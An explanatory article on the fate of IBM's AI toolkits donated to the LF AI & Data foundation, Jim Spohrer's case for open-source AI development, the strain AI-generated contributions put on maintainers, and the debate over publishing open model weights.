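ART's developers are still working on it, though slowly. In October 2026, the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page on LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's project-tracking service, rated the project's health "Fair", at 43 out of 65. The maximum was 65 because LFX had no data for its security category. The pace of development lowered the score. ART had three active maintainers who could approve code changes, and the median response time was 30 days.

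Three maintainers are better than one, but a month is a long wait for someone who has found a fault, so a company relying on ART would need engineers who could fix problems themselves.

### AIF360 and AIX360 stay in incubation

AIF360 and AIX360 entered incubation on the same day as ART and were due to reach an 18-month milestone on 18 December 2021. Both were still in incubation when the foundation stopped maintaining its project table on 17 October 2024.

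The table isn't fully reliable, since it also lists Flyte, Kedro and Marquez in incubation, although all three have votes on the council as graduated projects. But the council's voting list includes ART and neither of the other two toolkits, so those two probably haven't graduated.

Missing the milestone is weak evidence of failure, because more than a dozen other projects had missed theirs. The council is supposed to review every project each year. Its archived agendas, which don't cover every meeting, list many projects for review from 2021 to 2023, but not AIF360 or AIX360. The last agenda item to name either toolkit is from 8 October 2020, when each had 12 minutes for a presentation.

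When Ecosyste.ms collected its figures in 2025, AIF360 had received only two code changes in the past year, from two people. Over its history it had received 358 changes from 72 people. Samuel Hoffman, one of the IBM researchers who created it, had made about 45% of them, and a project that depends this much on one person can stall when that person moves to other work.

AIF360 still had about 21,600 downloads a month from the main Python package index, though this isn't a count of users, because automated systems can download a package repeatedly. Its instructions covered Python only up to version 3.11, which came out in 2022. AIF360 depends on particular versions of many other Python packages, so without regular updates, its users will find it harder to install alongside newer software.

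LFX Insights' *LF AI & Data* still listed both toolkits in March 2026. It marked some other projects as archived, but not these two. For AIF360 at least, the foundation's hosting has kept the code available under neutral ownership but has not attracted enough developers to keep the project active.

### IBM's place in the foundation since

In 2023 Haddad announced for a second time that IBM had become a Premier member, so the 2023 date in IBM's own history is probably not a mistake. IBM may have left the tier and come back, or the foundation may have publicised a renewal as an upgrade.

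Haddad also wrote that the foundation was hosting nine IBM projects. In 2025 IBM gave it three more, which the council accepted, according to the Linux Foundation. Docling turns documents such as PDFs into data that other software can use. Data Prep Kit cleans and converts data for language models. BeeAI helps developers find, run and combine AI agents, including agents built with different frameworks.

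LFX's figures for March 2026 show how differently IBM's gifts have fared:

| Project | Year IBM gave it | Contributors | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2020 | 710 | 67 |
| AIF360 | 2020 | 389 | 48 |
| AIX360 | 2020 | 139 | 21 |
| Docling | 2025 | 2,620 | 373 |
| BeeAI | 2025 | 253 | 32 |
| Data Prep Kit | 2025 | 138 | 7 |

LFX's contributor counts must include people who don't write code, since Ecosyste.ms found only 72 code contributors for AIF360. Even so, Docling had more than twice as many contributors as the three older toolkits combined. The figures don't separate people who joined before a project's transfer from those who joined later, so they can't show how much the foundation's hosting helped.

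Like the old projects, the new ones are led by IBM employees. The foundation's 2025 list of technical leads gives IBM addresses for 12 of its 73 projects, including all six in the table.

Yiwen Li of IBM was elected chair of the foundation's outreach committee for 2022 but resigned on 31 December 2021. By 2025, IBM's Brad Topol was chairing the Governing Board. In 2026, LF AI & Data's *Governing Board* listed Adam Miller of Red Hat, which IBM owns, as chair of the technical council, Spohrer's old post.

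## Spohrer's case for open AI development

Spohrer made his case for open source in a two-page column for *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The column ran in spring 2021, but he probably wrote it in late 2020, because he uses the foundation's new name and says AI is 64 years old, counting from a 1956 workshop. At the time, he directed Cognitive OpenTech and chaired the foundation's technical council.

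Spohrer (2021) begins *The Role of Open-Source Software in Artificial Intelligence* by saying that what surprised him most about AI was how much open-source software had advanced it. The start-up where he began his career kept its code secret. By 2020, companies such as Databricks and Seldon were publishing code first and using it to win customers.

To show the size of the field, he uses figures from the foundation's online catalogue of open-source AI projects:

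- The catalogue tracked about 300 projects, with about a million lines of code changes every two weeks.
- The projects had more than 1.5 million GitHub stars.
- The public companies with projects in the catalogue had a combined market value of $13.94 trillion.
- The start-ups with projects there had raised $53.9 billion.

The first two figures show a busy field. Projects averaged about 3,300 changed lines every two weeks and 5,000 stars each, though a few famous projects probably account for much of both. The money figures are weaker evidence, because they include the whole value of any company with a project in the catalogue, even if little of its business depends on open source. Because the catalogue also included TensorFlow and PyTorch, which Google and Facebook controlled at the time, the figures are evidence that open source was popular but not that open governance was.

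Spohrer's main argument is that the supply of people who know a piece of software grows faster when its code is open than when it is proprietary, because students and independent programmers anywhere can get the code, learn it and help improve it. Their work also produces documentation and test cases. He argues that companies can then spend their scarce resources on more advanced work, start-ups can get going sooner, and customers have more products to choose from.

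He adds two shorter arguments: open code lets researchers repeat each other's experiments, and vendor-neutral governance helps projects succeed in the long term.

### Whether more contributors improve the code

Outsiders can't study code that a company keeps secret, so open code gives students more to learn from. But Spohrer offers no figures for his claim that talent grows faster around open code. Learning a program is also very different from improving it. AIF360, for example, gets far more downloads each month than it has ever had code contributors.

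Since Spohrer wrote the column, AI has made contributing much easier. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reported that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those on large projects, had seen contributions grow since the rise of generative AI. But the researchers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests (proposed code changes), and 31% in large projects, were "AI slop", low-quality work that people produce with AI.

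Suppose a project used to receive 40 pull requests a month, all usable, and now receives 60, of which 45 are usable and 15 are slop. Its maintainers have to review 20 more pull requests to get five more usable ones. If they have no extra time, they may approve fewer good changes than they used to.

The 25% is an estimate, and two maintainers could disagree about what counts as slop. The Linux Foundation invited both contributors and maintainers to take part, whether or not they used AI. Red Hat, which IBM owns, sponsored the research, and LF AI & Data supported it. These organisations all promote open source, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem and more reason to stress the benefits. According to the announcement's headline, AI halves coding time, which would double output per hour, but the summary gives a productivity gain of up to 50%.

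There is a similar problem with bug reports. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). By March 2026, some were getting hundreds at once. Anyone could set up OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to search projects for possible bugs and report them automatically. Robinson said many people submitting reports couldn't answer maintainers' follow-up questions.

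Spohrer assumed that people would learn the code before they improved it, so that each contribution would also train someone. That assumption can fail when a person submits an AI agent's work, because the person may learn nothing, in which case the project gains no future maintainer.

Some projects have responded with rules. Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts AI-generated contributions if the sender discloses them and a person has taken part. FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services, rejects low-effort submissions and may block the accounts that send them. These rules reduce the waste, but someone still has to enforce them. Extra contributors help a project if it has enough skilled reviewers, and Spohrer doesn't explain in his column who will pay those reviewers.

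### Whether open code makes research repeatable

Spohrer sums up his argument about research as "read, redo, and report". A researcher reads a paper, gets the code, repeats the experiment, and reports any new insight or improvement. He credits this practice with speeding up AI research, especially in deep learning.

Rerunning someone's code can confirm that it produces the published number, but it will also repeat any mistake in the code. A researcher who can read the code has a chance of finding the mistake. The Linux Foundation's *Charting Strategic Directions for Global Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) similarly argues that open science helps people reproduce results and check systems for bias and security flaws.

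Spohrer recognises that code is often not enough. He lists data and computing power as the other ingredients, and concedes that computing power, unlike software, is mostly proprietary. A student can repeat a small experiment on a laptop, but repeating the training of a leading language model takes a huge data set and more computing power than most universities can afford, even if the developer publishes all the code.

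Many developers publish much less than that. In *Reflecting on generative AI*, a Q&A on his blog service-science.info after a November 2023 lecture, Spohrer wrote that Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, used to test language models a lot. Davis reluctantly stopped when the vendors became more secretive, because he could no longer run scientifically useful experiments. His case supports Spohrer's view that research needs openness. It also shows that progress in open-source software hadn't opened the best-known AI models to scientific study.

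### Neutral governance or company backing

Spohrer writes in a single sentence on governance that IBM favours foundations where no single vendor is in charge, because they give projects a better chance of "long-term success". He doesn't compare foundation projects with projects run by one company.

Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, provide some evidence on which projects last. They used keywords from the documentation of known fairness tools to search GitHub for similar projects. They recorded whether each project came from industry, academia or an individual, and counted signs of outside interest such as stars, pull requests and forks. To judge whether the fairness projects were maintained, they used a classifier trained on 1,003 software projects whose maintenance status earlier researchers had labelled.

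It classed 32.2% of them as active and 62.7% as inactive, while the owners of the remaining 5.1% had archived them, which prevented further changes. The abstract states that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years, but the main text never shows how the researchers reached that figure. They also give the number of projects as 50, 61 and 62 in different places, while the maintenance percentages fit a total of 59. The finding that most of the projects had stalled is more reliable than the exact 53%.

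Projects from industry and other non-academic organisations were the most stable. About 43% of the tools came from industry, and these generally had the most pull requests and forks. Microsoft's responsible-AI toolbox had 637 merged pull requests in 2022.

Company backing seems to explain this better than neutral governance does. A company can pay people to fix bugs for years, while a doctoral student who builds a tool will usually graduate and move on. But Mim and her co-authors sorted projects by where they came from, not by who governs them. They counted AIF360 as an industry project because IBM created it, although a foundation hosts it. Their results therefore can't show whether a project does better after its owner gives it to a foundation. Testing that would require comparing similar projects with and without a foundation, while accounting for how many paid developers each had.

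AIF360 also shows that popularity is a poor guide to whether a project is being maintained. Mim and colleagues counted 838 forks of it, more than twice as many as Microsoft's toolbox had, but AIF360's developers had nearly stopped changing the code.

One of the study's results does support Spohrer's case. Active projects had on average about 14 more contributors than inactive ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. More contributors may keep a project going, or people may prefer to join projects that are already busy.

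Neutral governance may still protect competitors that depend on the code, a benefit the study didn't measure, but it doesn't supply developers to write the next version. A project needs both that protection and paid developers, and Spohrer's phrase "long-term success" covers both without distinguishing them.

### What he has said since leaving IBM

Since retiring from IBM in 2021, Spohrer has written more about the users of AI than about its developers. Between December 2022 and June 2023, he answered a survey by the Pew Research Center and Elon University on how digital life might change by 2035. He posted his answers on service-science.info as *Survey questions and predictions*. He predicted a greater emphasis on open, replicable science that would let "the masses" understand and repeat important experiments, which extends his column's argument from researchers to everyone. He also expected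 publishers to be slow to adopt open science, and feared that a winner-take-all attitude would dominate relations between the US, Russia, China and India.

In February 2023, Spohrer warned in *Upskilling With AI*, on service-science.info, that AI tools' technical limits would cause a wide range of harms and that users had to take responsibility for understanding those limits.

Spohrer made his clearest later statement on openness in the November 2023 Q&A, when a student asked about digital twins, in this case AI models of individual people. He replied that large companies were already building them for their own purposes. "I am pro open source builders and makers," he wrote, adding that he didn't want a company or "bad actors" to hijack his own twin. When another student asked whether a few companies' power over AI could be a problem, he said yes and suggested looking up "regulatory capture",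 in which companies gain control over the officials who are supposed to regulate them.

Spohrer didn't think AI's progress could be controlled. He expected bad actors to learn AI and exploit it, so he wanted responsible people to understand the technology and prepare. On the EU's AI Act, he deferred to the researcher Gary Marcus. He favoured open source, but used closed products when they worked well. According to service-science.info, he was using the proprietary services ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Bing AI, and compared their answers to catch mistakes.

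Spohrer often links openness with trust. In the column, he mentions IBM's donation of the fairness, robustness and explainability toolkits just before he praises neutral governance. In 2023 he was still recommending IBM's contributions to the foundation as aids to trustworthy AI. Open code lets outsiders check how a toolkit calculates its results, but not the model being tested. A bank, for example, can run AIF360 in private, keep its model and data secret, and publish only the results it likes.

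In June 2026 he gave a talk on AI as a service, which usually means that customers pay to use a model on someone else's computers. The talk was for ISSIP, the International Society of Service Innovation Professionals, a non-profit that he helps to run. ISSIP's *AI as a Service Series* had announced questions for an interview with him that May, including how he would define the term and how providers and customers create value together.

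His forecasts about AI itself have had mixed results. When he was elected in May 2020, he told the LF AI Foundation that AI "will take decades to solve". Six years later, AI agents could search open-source projects for bugs and report them on their own, and AI was making many programmers much faster. Little in his remark suggested such rapid progress. But for Spohrer, solving AI takes more than ability. In 2023 he said that artificial general intelligence would need memories of its own life and the capacity to take legal responsibility for its actions, and that he expected it no earlier than 2035 to 2040. An agent that can find bugs doesn't meet either condition.

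### Who controls the computing power

Spohrer's concession about computing power leads to a serious objection, which David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made in *Open (For) Business* (2023). They argued that a few large companies control the computing power and data needed to build the biggest models. In their view, publishing code doesn't make the industry much more competitive because it doesn't give anyone else those resources.

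Openness can even help the large companies. Developers who learn a framework from Google or Meta tend to build systems that suit that company's products. The company also gets free improvements and can hire people who already know its software. Spohrer describes much the same process in his column, but as a benefit to everyone. Start-ups do benefit from getting good software free, though they may still have to rent computers from the company that wrote it.

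Supporters of openness reply that people can benefit from a model without being able to build one. Fortune (2025) argued that open models let a small business run AI on its own machines, keeping its data private and avoiding per-use fees. Proprietary models often performed better, but the gap was narrowing. According to a Linux Foundation write-up, participants at a 2025 strategy forum also thought that small models were increasingly rivalling large ones.

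Restricting access can concentrate power too. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* calls for governments to help ensure that the most capable models serve the public interest. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objects that people with full access to a model have far more power than those who can only use a restricted service. If AI becomes very powerful, the few with full access will have a large advantage over everyone else.

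These replies are convincing about the use of AI. A business with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices or shuts down its service. The replies are weaker on who develops AI, because that business still can't afford to train the next model and has to hope a richer company publishes one. Open software and open models can therefore spread the benefits of AI widely while a few companies still decide what gets built.

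### Why open weights are a separate question

Spohrer defends open software in his column, but his argument doesn't settle the case for open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download and run the model. Programmers can find a mistake in open-source code by reading it and then send in a correction, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Users can train a published model further, though this usually produces a separate version instead of improving a shared one. They also can't repeat the original training without the data and computing power.

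Publishing a model's weights also carries different risks from publishing software. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can block a user who is planning an attack, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Software can also be dangerous and hard to recall, as maintainers found with OpenClaw. But a capable model can help people do many kinds of harm, including some that its developer never tested for.

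A writer for Tech Policy Press supports the open-source movement but opposes further releases of the most advanced "unsecured" models. He argues that society can't yet contain the risk, and that other methods could provide many of the same benefits. He doesn't think every open model is dangerous, and he favours rules with thresholds.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues, by contrast, that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when a risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. It adds that regulators should consider how confident they can be in estimates of the risk, since many arguments for restrictions depend on speculation.

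Both sides accept that some models could be too dangerous to publish, but they disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable if a government can reverse its decision later. With open weights, it can stop new releases but can't undo past ones. On the other hand, if regulators block a model over a risk that is actually small, researchers and businesses lose its benefits, and people may never find out that the decision was wrong.

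Both supporters and critics of open AI development can cite how quickly models spread. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. People wanted these models and got them quickly, but that speed also means a developer who discovers a danger after release will probably be too late to contain it.

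The economic benefits are harder to measure. The Centre for Future Generations found few studies of open weights, so it looked at related research, including a 2024 estimate that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. That estimate is good support for Spohrer's column but much weaker evidence for the benefits of open weights, because it covers software that people can read, repair and combine with other programs.
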